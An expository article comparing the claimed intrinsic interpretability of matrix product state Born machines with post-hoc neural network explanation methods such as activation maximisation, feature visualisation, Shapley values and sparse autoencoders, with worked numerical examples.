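# Intrinsic interpretability of probabilistic tensor networks compared with post-hoc explanation of neural networks

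## The claim that tensor networks explain themselves

Interpretability is the study of how to find out what a trained machine learning model has learned and why it gives a particular output. This is hardest with neural networks, which store what they have learned in numerical weights, billions of them in large systems. A single weight means little by itself, so researchers run separate procedures on the trained network. Activation maximisation searches for the input that produces the highest value in a chosen part of the network or in its output. Feature visualisation adds constraints to that search so that people can make sense of the resulting image. Attribution methods such as Shapley values divide one output among the model's features, which are its individual input variables, such as pixels or the columns of a table.

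A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a tensor network expresses one very large tensor as many small ones, joined by summing over shared indices. Physicists developed the technique to describe systems of many quantum particles. Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*, date the first proposals for using the simplest type, the matrix product state (MPS), in machine learning to 2016. An MPS is a chain with one small tensor per feature. In its probabilistic form, called a Born machine, the chain assigns a number called an amplitude to every possible record, and the squared size of the amplitude is the record's probability. Anyone who has the trained chain can calculate the probability of a record or of one value of a feature, or how strongly two features are related.

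Some researchers conclude that such a model needs no outside explanation. *Tensor Networks for Explainable Machine Learning in Cybersecurity* (Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús, 2024 preprint; published in *Neurocomputing* in 2025) makes this claim most bluntly. The three researchers, all at the company Multiverse Computing, trained an MPS to flag attacks in computer logs and calculated each feature's von Neumann entropy, a measure of how closely the feature is tied to all the others. They write that classical deep learning might need activation maximisation or feature visualisation to approximate such insights, while an MPS "inherently provides them". In their conclusion, they repeat the point for probabilities, feature importance and correlations, all of which they obtain without additional tools.

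Researchers still make this claim. Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, trained a tensor network to recognise military vehicles in radar images. They call the entropy of a single feature an exact and data-independent measure of its importance, because the calculation uses only the model. The calculation is exact, with no sampling error, but a different training set would have given a different model and different entropies.

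Ran and Su (2023), in *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*, argue more broadly that machine learning faces a trade-off between interpretability and "efficiency". They define interpretability as how far a human can understand the cause of a decision, and by efficiency they mainly mean accuracy with a reasonable amount of computation. Deep neural networks are accurate but opaque, while older "white-box" probabilistic models, such as Bayesian networks, reason in statistical steps that people can follow but are far less accurate. Ran and Su suggest that tensor networks might offer both interpretability and efficiency, because they keep the probabilities and add the powerful algorithms that physicists built for quantum systems. They also propose using a feature's entropy as a measure of its importance. However, they say that a systematic framework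 of interpretability based on quantum physics still needs significantly more work.

### Probabilities and information

The quantities at stake are easiest to see with two features. Suppose a firm records the time of each login to its computers and the type of account, and a model has learned these probabilities:

| | Ordinary account | Administrator account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
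| Night | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells give the joint distribution. A marginal probability is the probability of one feature's value regardless of the other features' values. The marginal probability of an administrator login is 0.30. A conditional probability is the probability of one feature's value when the values of other features are known. Given that a login came at night, the probability that it was an administrator's is 0.20/0.30, or about 0.67.

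Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable a feature is. The formula is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which gives 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit for a fair coin. Time of day has an entropy of 0.88 bits here, and so does account type. Mutual information measures how much one feature reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

If the two features were independent, the probability of a night-time administrator login would be 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, but in the table it is 0.20. The mutual information over all four cells is 0.88 + 0.88 − 1.57 = 0.19 bits.

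A column can have high entropy but no mutual information with the others. For example, a third column that records the toss of a fair coin would have the highest Shannon entropy of the three while revealing nothing about the other two. The tensor network papers use von Neumann entropy, which is a different quantity. It applies Shannon's formula to the eigenvalues of a feature's reduced density matrix, a small matrix whose diagonal holds the marginal probabilities. Aizpurua and colleagues read it as a measure of the feature's connection with the other features. This measure is borrowed from quantum physics, and Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI meets quantum information* that classical neural networks contain no true quantum entanglement, so analogies between entanglement and ordinary correlation "must be interpreted precisely".

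A table with four cells doesn't need a tensor network, but the table grows exponentially with the number of features. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, Ran and Su count about 10²³⁶ entries. An MPS instead stores roughly Mdχ² numbers, where M is the number of features, d the number of values each can take, and χ the bond dimension, which is the size of the index that joins two neighbouring tensors. It can still compute exact marginal and conditional probabilities at that size. This is an advantage over an autoencoder, the kind of neural network that Aizpurua and colleagues compare with their model, because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input and does not provide a joint distribution.

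The contrast is weaker for neural networks in general. Chen and colleagues describe explicit density models, including most large language models, that calculate the probability of a sequence by multiplying the conditional probabilities of each element given those before it. Such a network also gives the score of a whole record directly. However, it has no efficient, exact way to calculate other probabilities, such as the marginal probability of the last element when everything before it is unknown.

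### Intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability

A model is intrinsically interpretable if people can read its own quantities as an explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to the trained model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) draws a similar line between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else users can learn from the model. Lipton adds that the division is not absolute. Transparency has several levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once and step through a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, for instance whether it provably converges to a unique solution.

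An MPS of useful size has too many parameters to be simulatable. Ran and Su mention one for handwritten digits that has about 10⁸. An MPS is also not decomposable if its parts are taken to be the entries of the small tensors. Valverde and colleagues explain that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbouring tensors changes the entries of both but leaves the full tensor unchanged. Infinitely many sets of entries therefore describe the same distribution, and some researchers use this freedom to hide private training data. Probabilities and entropies are readable and stay the same when the entries change in this way, but someone has to calculate them by summing over the rest of the chain. Aizpurua and colleagues compare these calculated quantities with the raw weights of a neural network, which is an uneven comparison because the counterpart of a weight is a tensor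 entry.

The claim to intrinsic interpretability therefore rests on certain questions about the model having exact answers that are practical to compute, a property that Lipton's levels do not quite cover. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the best argument for valuing this property. Rudin treats a post-hoc explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would replace the original, so any explanation that people actually need must be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. The explanation may also rely on different features from the original. For example, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin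 replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An inherently interpretable model avoids the problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs.

The argument is weaker against activation maximisation, which produces an input rather than a substitute model. Anyone can check the activation by feeding the input back through the network, but the conclusions people draw from that input are open to doubt.

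Rudin, whose paper Ran and Su cite, also rejects the dilemma they start from. For structured data with meaningful features, Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, and reports that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset in a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. If that holds for computer logs and similar tables, a tensor network has to compete not only with neural networks but also with short rule lists and sparse linear models, which are far easier to understand. Language is a harder case. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, a forum post, describes 500-million-parameter language models in which a tensor variant needed about 4% more batches of data to match the standard design. That comparison bears only on accuracy, not on whether anyone can interpret the resulting model.

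The MPS might more easily count as interpretable under a wider definition. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), most of applied Bayesian statistics could be considered interpretable, since its models must follow an interpretable generative process. An MPS also generates records, but it does this by multiplying matrices whose entries don't correspond to anything in the log.

People can draw false conclusions from even a perfectly transparent model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two features and a target Y. Let X₂ be independent of Y, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 1, since X₁ + X₂ = Y. Yet X₂ has no statistical association with Y, and the model uses it only to cancel the noise in X₁. Haufe and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor variable. Age can be one when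 a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises from a baseline that depends on age, and the model uses age to correct for that baseline. Someone who reads the weight on age correctly could still wrongly conclude that age is linked to the disease.

An MPS trained on X₁, X₂ and Y together would let an analyst calculate the mutual information of each pair, which a list of weights would not. If the MPS had learned the distribution well, the value for X₂ and Y would be close to zero. The analyst could not see this from a single number for how strongly X₂ depends on all the other variables, because that number would be above zero due to the dependence between X₂ and X₁.

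### Five questions about importance

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "importance". One of its meanings concerns the inside of a neural network. In the standard form that Chen and colleagues give, each layer calculates h_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ h_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ). It takes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adds constants, and applies a nonlinear function σ. Each component of h_ℓ, in any layer between the input and the output, is a hidden unit. Its value rises for some inputs and falls for others, but we can't tell from the formula which inputs do which.

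Someone who asks which features matter, or what a model has picked up, may want to know any of the following.

1. Which features depend on each other in the learned distribution? In the login table, learning that it is night raises the probability of an administrator account from 0.30 to 0.67.
2. Which features moved this score? Haufe and colleagues quote the case of a model that predicts flu for one patient, where sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.
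3. Which features does the model need for accuracy? Scharf and colleagues altered one background pixel in every radar image so that its brightness gave away the type of vehicle. The network they trained on these images scored 99.3% on test images with the altered pixel and 92.68% on the originals.
4. What does a hidden unit respond to? Lipton describes an experiment in which researchers changed images so as to enhance chosen hidden units, and dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training set contained so many animals.
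5. What causes what in the world? Lipton also recounts a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. The pattern in the data was real: such patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model for triage would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive.

The answers can differ widely. In the asthma example, the condition was associated with survival and lowered the predicted risk, but it did not protect anyone.

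Activation maximisation is used to find out what a hidden unit detects, while single-feature probabilities and entropies describe dependence in the learned distribution. The insight that Aizpurua and colleagues say an MPS inherently provides, and that activation maximisation would only approximate, is how strongly each feature is entangled with the rest. Activation maximisation doesn't measure this. An MPS also has no hidden units of the kind found in a neural network. The nearest equivalent is the set of indices that join its tensors, and their individual values have no fixed meaning because of the rewriting that Valverde and colleagues describe. Entropies therefore can't be used to find out what a unit in an image classifier detects, nor can joint probabilities be read from the image that maximises a unit.

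The radar experiment is good evidence that a feature's entropy can still be useful. The altered pixel had by far the largest entropy, so an analyst could have spotted it without access to clean images. However, the network was a classifier with an extra index for the type of vehicle, and the researchers had deliberately tied the pixel to that label. In general, a feature's entropy reflects its ties to everything else in the tensor, including other pixels, so a high value does not show that the feature is tied to the label.

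Drawing conclusions about the world from the model is harder still. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026) cautions that the entropies it computes are properties of the learned representation, not direct neurobiological measures. It treats these entropies and Shapley values from a second model as complementary probes.

Nobody can yet measure how much interpretability tensor networks add overall. Valverde and colleagues are sympathetic to the approach and count tensor networks among the few architectures that combine efficiency, interpretability and privacy. But they find that the literature lacks standard metrics and protocols for judging how interpretable these models are, and that validation on complex real-world models remains limited. Most demonstrations use small datasets such as handwritten digits. Tensor networks are practically absent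 from banking and healthcare, where explanations are legally required or the stakes are high enough to need them. Valverde and colleagues attribute this to the structure of a field led by physicists and mathematicians, and see no fundamental theoretical obstacle. They also say the literature often overlooks that the interpretability guarantees apply to models built as tensor networks from the start, and do not necessarily carry over to a neural network later converted into tensor form.

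## How activation maximisation, feature visualisation and attribution work

Researchers developed activation maximisation and feature visualisation mainly on image classifiers, whose inputs are pixels. Each hidden unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so researchers can display its weights as a picture and see, for example, that it detects an edge. Units in deeper layers take their inputs from other units, so a picture of their weights would mean little.

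The simplest way to study a deeper unit is to run many images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, point out that this leaves open how many images to keep and which part of each one mattered. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, describe a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass, where nobody can tell from the picture whether the grass matters to the unit. Erhan and colleagues proposed constructing the input from scratch instead, a technique they called activation maximisation.

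### Gradient ascent on the input

Erhan and colleagues look for the input

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the unit's activation (before the nonlinear function), x is the whole input, and ‖x‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without a limit on length, the search could often raise the activation forever by multiplying the input by ever larger numbers. Later work usually replaces the fixed length with a penalty R(x) on unwanted inputs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, write this version as

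x* = arg max [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where a(x) is again the activation. Training a network adjusts the weights to fit fixed data. Activation maximisation uses the same machinery but holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. The procedure of Erhan and colleagues has five steps.

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the gradient of the activation with respect to the input. This gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the activation rises as the pixel's value increases.
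3. Move the image a small step ε along the gradient: x ← x + ε ∂h/∂x.
4. Rescale the image so that its length equals the average length of the images in the dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation has almost stopped rising.

Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum, an input that activates the unit more than similar inputs do but less than some other input would. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. Most starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the input. When they fed each pattern back into the network, it mostly activated the unit it was made for. Their images had at most 784 pixels, which made the search easier than in later work.

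For a unit in the first layer, activation maximisation can be solved directly, without a search. The unit's activation is w·x + b, which is largest among inputs of norm ρ at x = ρw/‖w‖, so the method returns the unit's weights, rescaled.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied activation maximisation to the outputs of a classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximised S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where S_c(I) is the network's score for class c on image I, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They had centred the training data on zero, so they started from an all-zero image and added the average training image back at the end. A single resulting image often combines several aspects of a class.

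A classifier turns its raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j). Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score S_c because the search can raise P_c by lowering the scores of the other classes, without making the image any more typical of class c. However, Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image with a high raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to score highly for "impala" too. They suggest maximising the softmax probability or its logarithm to produce an image that is specific to one class.

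### Why the result looks like noise

Without a good penalty, the search usually produces an image that people can't interpret. The survey shows one that a network classified as a bell pepper, although people see only fine, garish noise.

The noise comes partly from the number of pixels. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels, the size in the survey, has about 155,000 input values. If each changes slightly in whichever direction raises the activation, the total effect can be large even when no single change is visible. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but the objective alone does not require this. The network's design also contributes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that the operations that shrink an image from layer to layer leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, though they say that nobody fully understands the noise.

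If the search starts from a photograph, it can find an adversarial example, such as a very slightly altered image of a school bus that the network labels "ostrich". These images activate the unit strongly, which is all the objective requires, but they are of little use for learning what the unit detects in ordinary photographs.

Feature visualisation adds constraints to make the image legible. One is smoothing. The total variation penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

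R(x) = Σ ( |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}| )

Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, which the unit may be detecting.

Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. This removes the effect of noise that depends on exact pixel positions, while preserving that of shapes such as circles.

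Olah and colleagues also change the space they search. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. They run gradient ascent on the strengths of these waves, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy, and remove the correlation between colours. Fine ripples are weak in photographs, so this scaling makes them grow slowly. The objective has the same maxima as before, but the search takes another route and may end at a different maximum. Their standard recipe has 2,560 steps, each of which shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The researchers chose these settings, which do not come from the network under study.

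Such remedies make the texture more natural but rarely produce a whole object. The survey describes images for "bell pepper" that show several scattered pieces of pepper. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, or the search may be unable to assemble a whole pepper because it changes pixels one by one.

A single picture can also be misleading because it may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Olah and colleagues visualised a unit and got a picture that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. They then generated several images at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit detects the texture of fur. The real images that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

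### Learned generators and image priors

To get whole objects, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched a much smaller space. They took a generator, G, a network trained to reconstruct photographs from a code of 4,096 numbers, and looked for the code

z* = arg max [ a(G(z)) − λ‖z‖ ]

The gradient passes back through the network under study to the image, then through the generator to the code. Because only the code changes, the search can reach only images that the generator can produce. The results look far more like photographs, with single, coherent objects.

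To test whether the coherence came from the generator, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of normal images and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered images were cut into quarters and reassembled at random for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. They then used the original generator to visualise the output units. The images for the altered classes showed the matching alteration, while those for the normal classes mostly looked normal.

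This is good evidence that the generator does not force natural colours and intact objects on every unit, but it can't rule out other distortions. For hidden units, the method produced poor images of human and animal faces. Image quality also fell as the network under study became less like the one used to train the generator.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, explain what such constraints do in terms of probability. They combine a model of images with a classifier:

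p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Here p(x) is the prior, the probability of the image before anyone considers the class, and p(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class y for that image. For a fixed class, Bayes' rule gives

log p(x|y) = log p(x) + log p(y|x) − log p(y)

The last term doesn't depend on the image, so finding the most probable image for a class means maximising log p(y|x) + log p(x). This has the same form as a(x) − R(x), with the penalty R(x) corresponding to −log p(x). A penalty on squared length, like the one Simonyan and colleagues used, amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on the average image. Using no penalty amounts to assuming that every image, including noise, is equally likely.

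A search for the maximum gives one image. To get a variety, Nguyen and colleagues draw samples with the update

x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + random noise

The ε₁ term makes the image more like images in general, the ε₂ term makes it more like the chosen class, and the noise lets the search move on to other images. The inference is approximate because the method omits a correction step from the standard sampling algorithm and has to learn the gradient of the prior from data.

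The classifier supplies only p(y|x). The prior comes from the researcher or a second network, so two researchers with different priors can get different pictures of the same unit without either making a mistake. According to the survey, a powerful prior makes it unclear whether a visual detail comes from the network or from the prior. An MPS learns p(x) itself, so nobody needs to add a prior afterwards.

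A hidden unit has an activation but usually no probability p(y|x). Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore use the distribution

q(x) = p(x) exp(β s(x)) / Z

where s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly to favour it, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Of all distributions with at least a given average activation, this one differs least from the prior, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The common practice of keeping only real images above some cut-off gives a distribution that, at the same average activation, is never closer to the prior and is usually further away. In this framework, activation maximisation finds a peak of a distribution, and the peak can be unlike a typical sample.

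A picture made with a strong prior can still reveal a fault that researchers can check without the prior. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", which produced images with branches but no birds. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still included a bird. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone can alter a network's visualisations with almost no change to its behaviour on ordinary images, which makes follow-up tests of this kind even more necessary.

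### Attribution

Feature visualisation describes what a unit responds to in general, whereas attribution deals with one output for one input, so it is suited to explaining a particular score. The term "attribution" often also covers related methods that measure a feature's effect over a whole dataset.

The simplest attribution uses the same gradient as activation maximisation but leaves the image alone. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the score near a given image I₀ by a linear function:

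S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The absolute value of each entry of w shows how sensitive the score is to the corresponding pixel. For colour images, the saliency map uses the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Computing the map requires only one backward pass through the network. A 2013 competition entry used such maps to locate objects, with an error of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%. Its network had learned from class labels alone, without information about where the objects were.

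A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. If a feature has already raised a score to its maximum, the gradient can be close to zero even though removing the feature would sharply lower the score.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature. An analyst measures the model's error on test data, shuffles one column so that each record gets another record's value, and measures the error again. The increase is the feature's importance. This works for any model and needs no gradients. Its main problem is correlated features. Shuffling can produce combinations of values that never occur, and if two columns carry the same information, shuffling one may barely increase the error because the model can still use the other.

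Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in a subset S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The second is the change in the output when feature i joins the features in S. The result is the average contribution of feature i over all orders. The values of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this record and its average output. Calculating the values exactly generally involves every subset of features, so most software approximates them.

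The formula doesn't specify v(S). Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to average over values for the missing features, and there are two common ways to do this.

- Independent averaging draws the absent features from the data without regard to the present ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional averaging draws them from records that agree with the present features: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

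Suppose the time in the login table is night and the account type is absent. Independent averaging uses a probability of 0.30 for an administrator account, the overall rate, while conditional averaging uses 0.67, the rate at night. Independent averaging can feed the model combinations of features that never occur. Conditional averaging avoids this but requires the conditional distribution of the features, which an ordinary classifier doesn't contain. An MPS trained on the features could provide it.

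### A linear example

The differences between these methods show up even with two features. Let s be a signal and d a disturbance, independent of each other and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. One sensor picks up both, and the other picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

A unit with weights (1, −1) computes u = x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Activation maximisation at unit length scales these weights to give the input pattern (0.707, −0.707), in which the two features have equal magnitude and opposite signs.

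Now take a record with s = 1 and d = 2, so that x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and u = 1. For Shapley values with independent averaging, an absent feature takes its mean, zero. Then v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 3, v({2}) = −2 and v({1,2}) = 1. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ₁ = ½[(3 − 0) + (1 − (−2))] = 3
φ₂ = ½[(−2 − 0) + (1 − 3)] = −2

These add up to the output of 1. Yet x₂ is pure disturbance. Someone who sees only x₂ learns nothing about s.

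With conditional averaging, v({2}) is 0 and v({1}) is 1.5, because on average half of any deviation in x₁ is due to the signal. The Shapley values become 1.25 for x₁ and −0.25 for x₂. The value for x₂ shrinks but doesn't vanish, because x₂ helps once x₁ is known.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred pattern at unit length | 0.707 | −0.707 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, independent averaging | 3 | −2 |
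| Shapley value, conditional averaging | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 4 | 2 |
| Mutual information with s, in bits | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the last row shows that x₂ has no association with the signal. Shuffling x₂ raises the error from 0 to 2, twice the error from always guessing zero, because the shuffled disturbance no longer cancels the one in x₁ and adds a second one. The best model retrained on x₁ alone would have an error of 0.5. Permutation importance therefore measures how much this fixed model relies on x₂, and here it is four times the increase in error from removing x₂ and retraining.

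This is the suppressor variable example of Haufe and colleagues with the sign of one feature reversed, and x₂ has the same role as age in their medical example. Simonyan and colleagues write that in a linear model the magnitude of the weights defines the importance of the pixels. The magnitude does measure each pixel's influence on the score, but it doesn't show whether the pixel is associated with the class. Likewise, a Shapley value of −2 for x₂ correctly describes its contribution to this score, but it doesn't show that x₂ is itself indicative of s.

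Conditional averaging can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose another unit outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. For the same record, independent averaging gives x₂ a Shapley value of 0. Conditional averaging gives it 1, because someone who knows only that x₂ = 2 would expect x₁ to be 2 as well.

The choice of prior also changes the preferred pattern. Take the formula of Zhou and colleagues with s(x) replaced by u. If the prior is a Gaussian that treats x₁ and x₂ as independent with equal variance, as a plain penalty on squared length does, the most probable input is proportional to (1, −1). If the prior is the true distribution of the data, with covariance matrix Σ, the most probable input is βΣw:

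Σw = [2 1; 1 1] (1, −1) = (1, 0)

With the realistic prior, the second sensor no longer appears in the picture. The picture now shows what accompanies a high activation in real data, where a stronger signal raises x₁ and on average leaves x₂ unchanged. But the unit still subtracts x₂, which the plain penalty makes visible because it reveals the unit's weights. A more natural-looking picture can therefore hide a feature that the unit uses.

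### Sparse autoencoders and automated descriptions

The single hidden unit has turned out to be an awkward thing to visualise. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, and no single picture could describe it. Much recent work therefore applies these methods to the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network trained to reconstruct the activations h of one layer of a larger network through a wide middle layer:

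f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

A sparsity penalty keeps most entries of f at or near zero for any input, so each activation becomes a combination of a few entries. These entries tend to be easier to interpret than the original units. Papers often call them "features", but they are also called "latents" to distinguish them from input variables.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on a small image classifier and used activation maximisation to check the latents. For one of them, the search turned random noise into circles and then into the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik then changed the classifier's weights to suppress chosen latents. One latent was active for tower-like shapes, both in pictures of churches and in pictures of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered the accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network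 can recognise a church in other ways. A latent can therefore be active for a class that the model classifies almost as accurately without it.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) extended the method to the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most visualisations of its original channels were unclear. One, for example, mixed the eyes, paws and fur of various animals. Many latents gave clearer results, such as a human figure. One latent produced diagonal strokes in every picture. The real images that activated it had nothing else in common, so the pattern would have been hard to spot from those images alone.

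The search still needed a prior. It collapsed into noise unless it started from a plausible image, made by boosting the same latent inside the model. The search also pushed the diagonal latent's activation to 10.6, above its normal maximum of 3 to 4, so the picture shows an extreme case rather than a typical one. The results were judged by eye because the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) likewise finds that current methods often give unrecognisable images, and proposes matching the statistics of real images more closely.

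Text is harder to search because words can't be changed in small steps. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, looked for short prompts that activate latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. An existing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient to guess which replacements for a word or word fragment might help, then tests some of them. Cardoso and colleagues found these guesses noisy, and added a search that first builds prompts piece by piece from the model's own predictions. Their method reached a higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of 486 latents.

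They also tested whether prompts need a prior in the way that images do. Three people, including one of the study's authors, rated prompts for 60 latents. A penalty on unnatural text did not make the older method's prompts easier to interpret. Ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645), and many strongly activating prompts were gibberish that still contained the relevant pattern. By contrast, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found no correlation between activation and recognisability in images. The columns of a computer log often hold categories, so activation maximisation on such data would probably need a search like this one. Jaouni, Arlt and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Quantum Graph Dreaming*, applied activation maximisation to networks trained on quantum optics experiments, and found simple properties in the early layers and complex quantum structures in the deeper ones.

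An SAE can have many thousands of latents, too many for people to study one by one, so researchers now often use language models to describe them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a typical procedure. One language model receives up to ten of the text passages that activate a latent most, along with weaker examples, and writes a one-sentence description. A second model receives only the description and new passages, and predicts whether the latent will be active. The better its predictions, the higher the description's score. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) applies a similar test to images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra receives an explanation of a latent, in pictures or in words, and must pick which of two images activates the latent more.

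In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts took the same test using descriptions of latents from a system that retrieves medical texts. Their averaged predictions were correct for 27 of 30 passages. The latents came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so predictions for an average latent would probably have been less accurate.

A description that passes such a test says what a latent responds to, but may not say how the latent affects the output. *ADAG* (2026) therefore proposes separate descriptions of the text that activates a unit and the continuations to which the unit contributes. Another new method, the natural language autoencoder, describes a whole activation at once. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how one adapted copy of the language model turns an activation into text and a second copy turns the text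 back into an activation. If the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, the text carries enough information to rebuild it, though individual statements in the text could still be false.

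## How probabilities and entropies are read from a matrix product state

An MPS multiplies one small matrix per feature, and a computer can sum enormous numbers of these products exactly by working through the features one at a time. Its probabilities and entropies can therefore be computed without searching for an input, as activation maximisation does, or approximating over many subsets of features, as Shapley values usually require.

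### From a record to a probability

The model first turns each feature into a short vector. A feature with d possible values, such as the type of account in a login record, becomes a vector with a 1 in the position of its value and 0 elsewhere. For greyscale pixels, which run from 0 (white) to 1 (black), Stoudenmire and Schwab (2016), in *Supervised Learning With Quantum-Inspired Tensor Networks*, use

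φ(x) = [cos(πx/2), sin(πx/2)]

White becomes (1, 0), black becomes (0, 1) and mid-grey becomes (0.707, 0.707).

The MPS holds d matrices for each feature, one per possible value. The amplitude of a record is the product of the matrices for its values:

Ψ(v₁, …, v_N) = A₁^{v₁} A₂^{v₂} ⋯ A_N^{v_N}

The first matrix has a single row and the last a single column, so the product is one number. The matrix for a grey pixel is a mixture of the white and black matrices, weighted by the entries of φ(x).

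Each matrix in a matrix product state (MPS) is at most χ × χ, where χ is the bond dimension, so an MPS for N features with d possible values each needs at most Ndχ² numbers. For 20 yes-or-no features, the full probability table has 1,048,576 entries, while an MPS with χ = 10 has at most 4,000. If χ = 1, every matrix is a single number and the features are independent. With a large enough χ, an MPS can represent any distribution.

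The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities:

P(v) = Ψ(v)² / Z, where Z = Σ Ψ(v)² over all possible records

A Born machine squares the matrix product, which rules out negative probabilities while letting the matrix entries take either sign. The alternative is to forbid negative entries and use the product itself as the probability. *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (2019) points out that such networks include hidden Markov models, in which the entries can be the probabilities of moving between unobserved states. This gives them a direct meaning that a Born machine's entries lack.

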